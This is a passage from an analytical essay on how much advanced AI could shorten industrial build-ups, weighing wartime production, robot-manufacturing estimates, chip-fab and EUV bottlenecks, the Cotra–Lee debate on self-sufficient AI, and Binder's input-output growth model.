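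Projects that relied on a new or unproven process were more likely to fail, but they weren't always slower. Tesla in Shanghai and TSMC in Arizona already ran the same process elsewhere, and they reached volume production in 37 and 54 months. The other four projects depended on processes that were new to the builder or unproven. Willow Run reached volume in about 37 months and the rubber programme in about 30, but Northvolt never did, and Mesquite had made nothing usable after 40 months. Six cases are too few to prove that such processes make failure more likely, though the RAND plants also suggest it.

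Someone who already knew these times could have picked the feature to fit them. Terafab would be a fairer test, because nobody yet knows how long it will take. Musk's companies have never run a chip fab, so Terafab belongs with Northvolt and Mesquite on this feature, even though it is licensing Intel's process.

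## How much of these schedules AI could remove

The past cases show how long people took to build new industries, but a forecast about advanced AI also has to estimate how much of that time the AI would save. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, reports an argument from *AI 2027* that a superintelligence could do in one year what took three at Willow Run. He doubts this, but admits that he has only "vague heuristics" to object with, while the other forecasters had studied the question in detail.

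In *AI 2027*, the superintelligence starts with factories that already exist. The United States and China set up special economic zones, where the AI plans production and officials waive most regulations. People do much of the early construction, following the AI's instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. About six months after the AI's public release, the zones are making a million robots a month. *AI 2027* guesses that industry would convert about five times as fast as it did in the Second World War. At that speed, Willow Run would have reached full output in about seven months instead of 37.

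Better planning would have helped at Willow Run, but union officials foresaw the housing shortage there and still couldn't get homes built in time. A superintelligence that foresaw the same problem would also have had to persuade officials to act. Alexander expects it to be good at this, because persuasion is an ordinary skill and some people are already much better at it than others.

### A billion robots from car plants

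For production figures, Alexander recommends Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, considers a future in which robots can do most physical jobs as well as people. He estimates that converted car plants could then make about a billion humanoid robots a year, perhaps in under five years. The calculation is based on weight:

1. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, they weigh 135 billion kilograms.
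2. Assume that a converted plant turns out half as much weight in robots as it did in cars. That gives 67.5 billion kilograms.
3. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so the plants could make roughly 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion.

Todd thinks people would buy this many humanoids because they would be cheap. A humanoid costs about $100,000 now. If the cost falls by 20% each time production doubles, it would be about $10,000 after a thousandfold increase in production. Spread over three years of work, day and night, the hardware would cost about 40 cents an hour.

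It's reasonable to guess that half of the car industry could switch, since American carmakers were using about two-thirds of their machine tools for war work by June 1942. But a product's weight is a poor guide to how hard its parts are to make. By Denain and Rivière's figures, a billion humanoids would need six billion planetary reducers, one of the three main types of precision gear unit, and the world makes about three million a year. Some car gearbox factories might be able to switch to reducers, but Todd doesn't estimate how long that would take.

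Todd expects the build-up to take much longer if car plants can't convert. Raising output from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years if output doubles every year, as Tesla's car production did in many years. He guesses that a superintelligence could make a build-up two to ten times faster than in the past, which would cut the 17 years to roughly 1.7 to 8.5.

In a comment on Todd's estimate, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, guessed that output might grow tenfold a year at first and perhaps reach a billion after five years if people alone ran the conversion with wartime urgency. He thought it could take about one year with superintelligence directing everything. He had looked briefly at wartime figures and thought production of combat aircraft had grown tenfold in the first one or two years, then roughly doubled each year.

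The official figures fit the early part of that description if we allow two years. American output of military aircraft grew ninefold from 1939 to 1941. By 1944 it had grown 45-fold, but going from 10,000 robots to a billion is a 100,000-fold increase. Todd made a similar point in reply, though he agreed that superintelligence might speed things up another fivefold.

The early steps are easier to believe than the later ones. Heavy bomber output grew 42-fold in two years from a base of 61, and 10,000 robots is also a tiny base for a world industry. But the last tenfold step would require adding, within 12 months, enough factories and suppliers to make another 900 million robots a year.

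### What people could build by 2030

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots the world could be making per year by the end of 2030 without a superintelligence in charge. They suppose that robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. They base one estimate on past surges in demand and another on the factories and parts that robots need.

The first estimate for humanoids works like this:

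1. Current trends would bring output to about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière assume that it would by then be doubling every nine months, an annual multiplier of 2.5.
2. In the wartime cases they consider most comparable, the surge in demand raised the annual multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Applied to humanoids, this gives new multipliers of 3.5 to 5.5.
3. Three years at those rates would increase output 44-fold to 170-fold, to between 9 and 34 million a year. They round this to 10 to 30 million.

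The arithmetic is right, but much of the result comes from the trend before the surge. If humanoid output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 3.2 million without any surge in demand, and Denain and Rivière call this trend anomalous. The top of their range requires 5.5-fold growth for three years in a row. The fastest post-surge growth in their table is 4.65-fold a year, for synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing. If humanoid output grew 2.8-fold a year, as American fighter output did, it would reach only 4.4 million.

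The forecast also depends on whether one scales the multipliers, as Denain and Rivière do, or the doubling times. The surge in demand cut the doubling time for fighters from 37 months to 8. Cutting the humanoids' nine-month doubling time by the same proportion would give about two months, or roughly 64-fold growth a year. Scaling the multipliers is more cautious, and its results are much closer to what factories have achieved.

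The range of 1.4 to 2.2 fits drones less well. Denain and Rivière use it to forecast production of 150 to 600 million drones a year, and the same for wheeled robots. But the only drone case in their table, world production of FPV drones since the invasion of Ukraine, sped up by a factor of 1.2. With that factor, the same calculation gives about 95 million drones.

#### Factories and gearboxes

The second estimate begins with the time it takes to build factories. Denain and Rivière expect companies to spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of fast production before the end of 2030. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, as much as 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They estimate that building the plants would take about 40,000 construction workers and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people.

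Those figures assume that Agility's RoboFab will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. At its current output of 150 to 500 a year, making the same number of robots would take 12 to 40 times as much space. RoboFab also plans to employ 500 people in 70,000 square feet. At that ratio, 110 million square feet would require nearly 800,000 workers. Denain and Rivière expect larger factories to need fewer people per robot. The output per square foot they assume is close to that of car plants, but no humanoid factory has reached it yet.

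Reducers limit humanoid production more than any other part. Current plans should double their supply by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, enough for roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase supply 10-fold to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres, a thousand times coarser than the nanometre tolerances of chipmaking, and don't need clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers are already investing heavily and have their suppliers and customers nearby.

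Other parts would run short soon afterwards. The world makes enough torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position in the joints, for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take eight times as many of those sensors. More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus robot has around 50 actuators, the parts that produce movement, in each hand. If other makers copied this design, each robot could need three or more times as many reducers.

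The table compares the two estimates. All figures are yearly rates at the end of 2030, except for the first column.

| Robot | Output in 2025 | From past surges | Clearly achievable | More ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

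Estimates for humanoids and four-legged robots are lower when they are based on factories and parts than when they are extrapolated from past surges. Denain and Rivière think that building more than 15 million humanoids would take unusual luck, especially with reducers.

Besides assuming human managers, the study mostly leaves out robots that help to build more robots, which would matter more once many capable robots were at work. Its figures are therefore a baseline for *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence takes about six months to reach production of a million robots a month. That is 12 million a year, slightly above what Denain and Rivière call plausible for humanoids after three years of human effort.

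### Giving each stage its own speed-up

Statements like "five times faster" apply one number to a project whose parts would speed up by very different amounts. A more careful estimate gives each stage its own number:

T = Σ (t_i / s_i)

Here T is the total time with AI, t_i is how long stage *i* takes people, and s_i is how many times faster AI makes that stage. The table gives an example with three 12-month stages and invented speed-ups.

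| Stage | People alone | Speed-up | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and planning | 12 months | 10 | 1.2 months |
| Construction and machine deliveries | 12 months | 1.5 | 8 months |
| Ramp-up | 12 months | 1.2 | 10 months |
| Whole project | 36 months | 1.9 | 19.2 months |

A tenfold speed-up in design makes the whole project less than twice as fast. Making design twice as fast again would save only another 0.6 months, while doubling the speed of the ramp-up would save five months. To finish in one year, as in Alexander's version of the argument, the AI would also have to make the two physical stages 2.2 times faster on average.

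The formula assumes that each stage begins when the last one ends, but stages often overlap in real projects. Tesla, for example, began building in Shanghai before it had finished designing the whole plant. If construction starts halfway through design, people need 30 months and the AI needs 18.6, so the AI is only 1.6 times faster. When two jobs run side by side, the slower one determines how long both take. If a building takes 12 months and its machines take 18 to arrive, finishing the building sooner saves no time.

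Redesigning the product can save more than the formula suggests, because it removes work instead of speeding it up. Tesla solved its problem with the mat-placing robot by finding that the battery packs didn't need mats. Software can also replace difficult hardware. Denain and Rivière mention Physical Intelligence, a company whose robots do high-precision tasks with simple grippers. If better software let robots manage with simpler hands, manufacturers could make more robots from the same supply of reducers.

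But a redesign that relies on unproven processes can also reduce output after the plant opens, as happened in the chemical plants RAND studied. An AI could design a new kind of factory in a week, then spend months finding out why it didn't work. The more the design differed from past factories, the less the AI could learn from them.

A builder with enough money can skip some stages. xAI skipped most of the construction for Colossus by taking over an empty factory, and an AI company could do the same on a larger scale by buying a carmaker. Alexander noted in 2025 that OpenAI was worth more than the combined value of all American car companies except Tesla. But buying existing capacity doesn't create more of it, and Colossus still needed chips from fabs that already existed.

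Some stages consist of repeated attempts, and an AI could shorten these by reducing the number of attempts, even if each one took as long as before. Shang-Yi Chiang estimated that TSMC needed about six rounds of experiments, each lasting two to three months, to develop a new generation of chips. If an AI chose the experiments well enough to need only three rounds, development would take 6 to 9 months instead of 12 to 18.

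A speed-up for one project also may not apply to an entire industry. Musk could get chips sooner by diverting Tesla's order, but AI companies can't all do that at once. Similarly, if AI helps ten companies plan their fabs twice as fast, they will all still have to wait for ASML to deliver lithography machines.

### Chip fabs

An engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung chip fab in the United States estimates that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) able to do all white-collar computer work at ten times human speed would raise the growth rate of chip output by only 20 to 30% over the next two to three years. For advanced chips, the kind used for AI, growth would rise from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2%.

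The 20 to 30% applies to the growth rate, so the effect on output would be smaller. After three years, output would be 59 to 65% higher than today instead of 48% higher. The world would have about 8 to 11% more advanced chips than without AGI.

The engineer gives several reasons for expecting so little:

- **Lithography machines.** ASML and its suppliers need time to grind the optics and to assemble and test each machine. Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation at the fab.
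- **Yield.** Thousands of process steps affect one another in ways that nobody can fully simulate, so engineers have to make wafers and see what fails. A wafer can take months to go through the fab, and getting a leading-edge process to work well has usually taken one to two years.
- **Waiting times.** Concrete often needs around a month to reach full strength. Some faults in new equipment appear only after it has run for weeks or months.
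- **Existing automation.** Machines already do nearly everything in an advanced fab except maintenance and repair, so humanoid robots would add little. They could also be costly if they made mistakes, for instance by fitting the wrong seal in an expensive machine.

ASML's figures show the first of these limits. The company sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at around 65 machines. It planned to increase that capacity by 30% for 2027 and was studying whether it could add another 30% for 2028.

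| Year | EUV machines | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 44 | sales |
| 2025 | 48 | sales |
| 2026 | about 65 | capacity |
| 2027 | about 85 | planned capacity |
| 2028 | about 110 | capacity under study |

The capacity figures leave out ASML's newest EUV machines, which print finer patterns, but ASML sold only four of those in 2025. At 30% a year, capacity would double about every 32 months. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML doesn't expect even this growth to meet demand, and that in October it was looking for ways to expand further. While that shortage lasts, if an AI helped chipmakers build fabs faster, they would mostly end up with finished buildings that lacked EUV machines.

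AI could help more by getting extra output from the machines that fabs already have. ASML reports that it upgraded many of its customers' EUV machines in 2025, and it is selling more kinds of upgrade in 2026. It already uses AI to plan the order of steps in its own production, to diagnose faults and to predict how tiny temperature changes will affect a wafer, none of which requires new mirrors from Zeiss.

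The Samsung engineer's estimate is a judgement from experience, and the engineer is much less sure about what AGI could do than about how fabs work. The estimate also covers only three years, about as long as it takes to build one fab. If AI halved construction times next year, few of the extra chips would be made in that time, so the effect over ten years could be much larger.

The result also depends partly on the engineer's definition of AGI as a system that does office work ten times faster. Such a system might not invent a better way to print chips. The engineer would expect a larger effect if AI could predict yields without test wafers, replace EUV with something easier to make, or help ASML build more than 200 machines a year within two years, nearly twice the number ASML is considering for 2028.

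The argument about workers is the weakest. The engineer points out that beginners can train as fab technicians in eight to ten weeks, and that AI could make such training better and more widely available. But in Arizona, TSMC lacked people with experience installing chipmaking equipment, which a short course doesn't provide.

### Could AI learn what the experts know?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI could do without such people. They debate when AI will become "self-sufficient", meaning that if every human died, AI systems and their robots could maintain their power plants, mines and fabs and keep making more copies of themselves. Early in 2026 Cotra wrote that this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In their conversation, Cotra and Lee, in *How Long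 Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, gave these forecasts:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | more likely than not | |
| Within 20 years | | less than 10% |
| Median | 10 years or less | 50 years |
| Never | | 10 to 20% |

Self-sufficient AI is a much harder target than building a lot of factories quickly. In *AI 2027* the superintelligence uses human workers at first, as Ford did. Lee could be right that self-sufficient AI is 50 years away, even if an AI with millions of human employees built robot factories much faster than anyone has before.

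Lee imagines everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanishing, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because it would have lost what thousands of specialists know, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Little of this knowledge is written down, so an AI couldn't learn it by reading.

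Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge before anyone needs AI to run a fab alone, because automating the work would be profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and learn quickly by trial and error.

History supports Lee's point that textbooks leave a lot out. TSMC knew the process at its plant in Washington State but still had to send people to fix it, and the United States struggled to remake its old warhead material after most of the staff had gone. Both cases are also consistent with Cotra's first reply, since the problem was that the right people weren't there. An AI that had watched those people work for years might have kept what they knew. The EUV project in Shenzhen already films its recruits as they take machines apart and reassemble them, and recordings like these could help train an AI.

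Her second reply is harder to test against the historical record. Each round of trial and error in a fab takes months, however clever the experimenter. An AI might need far fewer rounds than people do, but we can't tell from past cases how many it would need.

Lee also questions whether automating a fab would pay. He expects that companies have already automated most of the routine work, so replacing the remaining staff would save some salaries without producing many more chips. Cotra answers that the main gain would come from building more fabs, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. Asterisk's Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, added that a shortage of trained people keeps hindering America's plans to make more chips at home. The Arizona delay supports Cotra and Collier on this point.

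Cotra doubts that regulation, custom or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work. That looks optimistic for chips, even leaving regulation aside, because ASML alone took 16 years to get from its first EUV prototype to a machine for high-volume production.

#### Brains and bodies

Cotra and Lee also disagree about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoids are of little use mainly because the AI that controls them isn't good enough. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades and heal itself. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week for a new elbow motor wouldn't be worth buying.

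Lee expects that once a humanoid robot can match a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion affordable, repairable ones. His example is Starship, whose small delivery robots drive along pavements at four miles an hour. They already worked well when he visited six years ago, and the company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Low profits may be part of the reason, so Starship is weaker evidence about how fast a robot that could do most manual jobs would spread.

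They also discussed a halfway stage in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them, much like the workers in *AI 2027*. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because mines, forests and telephone lines are spread across the world and each would need somebody nearby for jobs robots couldn't do. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest.

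Cotra and Lee largely agree about what evidence would change their minds. Cotra cites a Google DeepMind advance in general-purpose robotics, with videos of robots coping with slight disturbances. She expects this technology to improve meaningfully in the next couple of years, and would forecast robots later if it stagnated. Lee would watch how many humanoid robots companies make, how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. If their numbers rose rapidly, he would think he was probably wrong, even if the robots had poor hands, because people could redesign other machines to suit them.

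Reliability is harder to forecast. Lee says Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Factories could face the same problem. If a robot made one attempt a minute and succeeded 99% of the time, somebody would have to deal with about five failures per eight-hour shift.

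## How fast automated industry could copy itself

Some forecasters think automated industry could grow faster than history suggests, because every past build-up needed people. American aircraft makers had to find about two million workers during the Second World War, along with managers to organise them, and TSMC ran short of skilled installers in Arizona. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, treats the supply of workers as the basic limit on industrial growth in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), because companies can make more machines but not more workers. Binder points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace things that wear out. Doubling the number of factories would be pointless without people to staff them. But if robots could do the work, factories could make the robots too,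 and each round of building would supply the workers for the next.

Past industrial buildups ran short of materials and machines as well as workers. Synthetic rubber plants had to wait for butadiene, and aircraft plants for machine tools. An automated economy would still have to make these things, so its growth rate would depend on how quickly its machines and factories could produce more machines and factories.

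### Three stages

In Forethought's 2025 note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, as it does early in *AI 2027*. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because ordinary workers would come closer to the productivity of the best ones (a factor of two), AI would run companies better (a factor of three), and office workers would move into manual jobs (a factor of two).

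The factor of three looks too high. The best companies also have better equipment and locations, which good management can't quickly supply. In Binder's own calculations, AI can close only about a third of the gap between the more and less productive plants in a manufacturing industry.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. A network of factories could make all the parts, so no single robot would have to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at a very small scale. Small things are quicker to build, and Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. Their evidence comes from fruit flies and rats. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, but Epoch AI considers fruit flies a weak guide to what an AI could build. Their estimate is much more speculative than the ones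 for robot factories.

### Two routes to a doubling time of a year

Davidson and Hadshar first compare the value of American factories and machines with what they produce. In 2022 manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value added, which is the value of their output minus the materials and services they bought. At that rate they would need about two years to produce as much value as their own capital was worth:

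5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years

The note gives both figures in billions, but they must be trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) puts manufacturing value added at $1,970.5 billion in 2013, and NIST, the American standards agency, puts it at $2.3 trillion for 2022 in 2012 prices. The error doesn't change the ratio. The note's summary table also inverts the formula, but the calculation is right.

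Davidson and Hadshar shorten the two years to about one, mainly because they expect AI to run factories two to four times more productively. If factories put new machines to work at once, compounding alone would shorten the doubling time from two years to 1.4, although replacing worn-out machines would lengthen it again.

The second estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work day and night at twice the average human pace, so it might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

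Davidson and Hadshar consider this estimate too fast, because companies would have to build new factories instead of renting space in old ones, and build them in weeks. They lengthen the estimate to one to two years, then shorten it to about one year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost. They trust this method less than the first.

Both routes assume that robot makers reinvest everything they produce. In a comment on Forethought's note, one of its authors acknowledged that people now reinvest only about 20% of output, and that if this continued, robot numbers would take five times as long to double, so a doubling time of one year would become five. The note also concludes that the first doublings in the real world would probably take "a few years", which is more cautious than its headline.

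Later doublings could be faster. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect robot numbers to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. The stock would then grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years, compared with nine years at a constant rate. This speed-up depends on robots getting cheaper with experience, but Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer credited experience with only about half of the fall in wartime production costs.

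### Binder's input-output model

Manufacturing value added includes food, clothes and medicines, so the first route treats a shirt factory as if it could make machine tools. Binder's model, from the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, avoids this by tracking what each industry needs from the others.

The American government's input-output tables list what some 400 industries buy from one another. One entry might be the amount of electricity used to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

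Binder uses the tables to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it puts all its output back into production. A made-up economy with two industries shows how it works:

1. Making $1 of steel a year takes $1 worth of machines.
2. Making $1 of machines a year takes $1 worth of machines and 50 cents' worth of steel.
3. An economy that makes $100 of machines a year therefore needs $50 of steel, and the two industries together use $150 of machines.
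4. If nothing wears out, the new machines increase the stock by two-thirds each year. If machines needed no steel, the stock would grow by 100%.

With hundreds of industries, the calculation becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's output, and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials and services used up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the stock of equipment required. Output has to cover materials, replacements and new equipment, and the solution is the mix of industries that grows fastest while meeting that requirement.

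With free labour and American production methods from 2017, the growth rate g is 0.61 a year, which gives a doubling time (ln 2 / g) of about 14 months. The table adds one complication at a time, so each row includes those above it. The last column assumes that plants run day and night except during maintenance.

| Assumption | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 months | 10 months |
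| Robots and computers cost money | 15 months | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 16 months | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery take time | 18 months | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months |

The cost of robots has little effect on the doubling time, because *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes a robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. If plants ran day and night, making robots and computing ten times as expensive would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18. Raw materials also have a fairly small effect, since mining is a small part of the economy. Oil is the main exception, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

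Consumption has the biggest effect on how fast the economy grows. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and expects competition to push reinvestment higher. If two countries started equal and only one reinvested everything, it would have about twice the other's output after two years. That gives governments a strong reason to save, but voters might prefer to spend more of the gains.

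In an economy growing this fast, machinery would make up 17% of output, up from 1.1% today, and construction would make up 19.5%, up from 4.7%.

### What construction delays do

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses Tesla's Shanghai factory as an example of what is possible, but counts its 168 working days as about six months instead of nearly eight. The growth rates in the table also include no separate time for ramp-up, which took about 22 months in Shanghai.

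A simple equation shows how much such delays matter. Suppose each dollar of working capital produces ρ dollars of new capital a year, and new capital starts work after a delay of τ years:

dK/dt = ρK(t − τ)

If capital grows exponentially, this becomes g = ρe^(−gτ). The growth rate appears on both sides because the same delay reduces growth more in a faster-growing economy. The results below use ρ = 0.85, Binder's rate for free labour and plants running day and night.

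| Delay | Doubling time | Doubling time if capital is twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 5 months |
| 1 year | 16 months | 11 months |
| 2 years | 21 months | 15 months |

As with wartime fighter production, output can double in less time than a single project takes. But better machines help less when delays are long. Doubling their productivity halves the doubling time if there is no delay, but only cuts it from 21 months to 15 if there is a two-year delay.

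Because builders spend the money gradually, the average delay from construction is about half the construction time, or about four months for Tesla's plant. If output rose steadily during the ramp-up, that would add about 11 months, for a total of about 15. A 15-month delay across the economy would give a doubling time of about 18 months, so slow ramp-ups would weaken Binder's result but not overturn it.

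Binder later gave each industry its own delay, including extra time to get chip fabs running, and got nearly the same growth rate as before. But that version assumes AI eliminates permit delays and builds everything at the fastest speed anyone has demonstrated.

### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy couldn't grow this fast at first, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Binder starts with a simplified model in which investors build a separate, fully automated sector. Let K be that sector's capital and Y the output of the existing economy, which stays constant. Investors put a share s of Y into the automated sector each year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes:

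dK/dt = gK + sY

If the automated sector starts with nothing, its capital after *t* years is

K(t) = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. This takes capital worth κY, where κ is the capital-output ratio, the value of capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. Setting K(t) equal to κY gives e^(gt) = 1 + gκ/s, so the first doubling takes

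t = ln(1 + gκ/s) / g

Suppose g is 0.6 a year and κ is 3. If investors put in 13% of output, roughly the share that Americans now invest in physical capital, the first doubling takes 4.5 years. At 1% it takes 8.7 years, and at 0.1% it takes 12.5 years. Most of the growth comes from the automated sector's own reinvestment, so a small group of investors could start the process. The growth rate matters more than the initial investment: with investment at 13%, halving g to 0.3 lengthens the first doubling from 4.5 years to 6.9.

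The simplified model assumes that the old economy can sell the new sector whatever it needs. Binder's fuller version drops this assumption, follows 71 industries, and keeps consumption at or above today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Energy is the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and power plants are expensive. Binder finds that energy output would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

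Those figures also depend on saving and delays. If people reinvest half of output and new capital takes half a year to start operating, the first doubling of energy takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. If they reinvest only 30% and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Scrapping existing buildings and machines to reuse their parts would save a few months at most.

The model also assumes a planner who always knows which industry to expand next. American officials in the Second World War, by contrast, badly underestimated how much aluminium they needed. An AI might plan much better, but that would only help if investors and governments followed its plan.

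### Using factories from 1947

The estimate may be too low because it uses 2017 production methods, which companies chose when workers were expensive. A modern steel mill uses costly machinery so that it can employ few people. If robots made labour cheap, an older kind of mill with more workers and less machinery could be the better investment.

Binder tested this with American tables going back to 1947. The von Neumann growth rate in the 2017 tables is less than half the 1947 rate, because each dollar of output now requires more capital. Binder then had the model use the cheapest production method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for goods similar enough to compare, which covered only 97 of 398 industries. The model always used 2017 methods for robots and computers, since nobody could make them in 1947.

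The estimated doubling time is about seven months when using only the most comparable goods and leaving out offices and other things that exist for human workers. It falls to about five months after adding less certain comparisons, better management, and cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Binder's central range is four to eight months.

These figures are less reliable than the 2017 ones. A product can keep the same name for 70 years while its quality changes a lot, and it is hard to know whether robots could run an old factory as the model assumes. Construction delays also matter more at these speeds. Still, the calculation shows that a fast-growing robot economy might not need the most advanced factories for everything.

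### Could chips hold everything up?

Averages can hide a small industry that everything else needs. The tables distinguish about 400 industries, but the capital figures cover only about 70 broader groups. A chip fab is therefore counted as needing the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of the electronics industry, although fabs are among the most expensive factories in the world.

One critic told Binder that chips could become the bottleneck even if they were a small share of total capital, because extra spending might not expand such a complex industry quickly. Binder doubted this because the model requires few chips and allows for starting more projects to make up for long lead times, but admitted not having investigated the question in detail.

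The recent record supports the critic's view on advanced chips. ASML's planned expansion of EUV production is much slower than a doubling every year, and the engineer at Samsung expected even AGI to raise chip output only modestly within three years. Making chips ten times as expensive in the model doesn't fully answer the critic, because a higher price doesn't capture the possibility that there are no chips to buy.

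How much this matters depends on how many chips each robot worker needs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers. Replacing 100 million workers would then take about six million chips. But the plausible range for the computing power a human-level worker needs spans four orders of magnitude. If the figure were 100 times higher, the same workforce would need about 600 million chips, and fabs could hold back the whole expansion. Older kinds of chip, which can be made without EUV machines, might cover some of the robots' other needs.

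### Missing skills and slow institutions

The model assumes full automation from the start, so it can't be used to predict whether or when that will happen. A forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. *The AI Industrial Explosion* partly accepts this, since it describes forecasts of slow growth as implicit predictions that full automation won't happen.

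Binder replies that the expansion wouldn't stop just because a few tasks still needed people. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This works for tasks most people can learn quickly, but less well for jobs that take long experience, such as installing chipmaking equipment.

Institutions could also slow the growth of automated industry. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that how quickly AI affects the world will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

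In August, Binder had answered the general argument about slow adoption. He argues that a few years of delay would matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, and notes that people have taken up generative AI faster than they did personal computers. He also argues that if one state or country banned robot factories, another would get the profits, so a lasting ban would require nearly universal agreement.

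That argument works well for a single delay at the start, but many institutional delays recur. A company needs permits for each new factory and each connection to the electricity grid. If these added two years to every project, the simple delay equation would give a doubling time of 21 months instead of 10, for as long as the rules lasted. Governments could approve standard designs once and reuse the approval, and investors could move to places with faster permits. But they would still need local workers, suppliers and electricity until the automated sector could provide its own.

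### Would AI progress wait for factories?

AI could improve a great deal before any of this construction was finished, because the software loop runs on existing chips. But Davidson and Will MacAskill think the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry, as they discuss in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*. A plausible reason is that a second identical robot factory adds as much output as the first, whereas making the same discovery twice adds nothing. Each software improvement also tends to be harder to find than the last.

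Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, models this race in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026. He asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. In his model, this requires two things:

1. AI has to take over research tasks quickly enough. Otherwise, the tasks that only people can do hold up the rest.
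2. AI has to become cheaper to run quickly enough. Otherwise, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks without providing any more research labour.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each condition. The efficiency return is the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Above one, each round of progress more than pays for the next. Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so the return is

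ln 2.5 / ln 2.4 ≈ 1.05

or 1.07 with unrounded figures. The return for taking over tasks is much higher, at 3.45. It comes mainly from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, a length that has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

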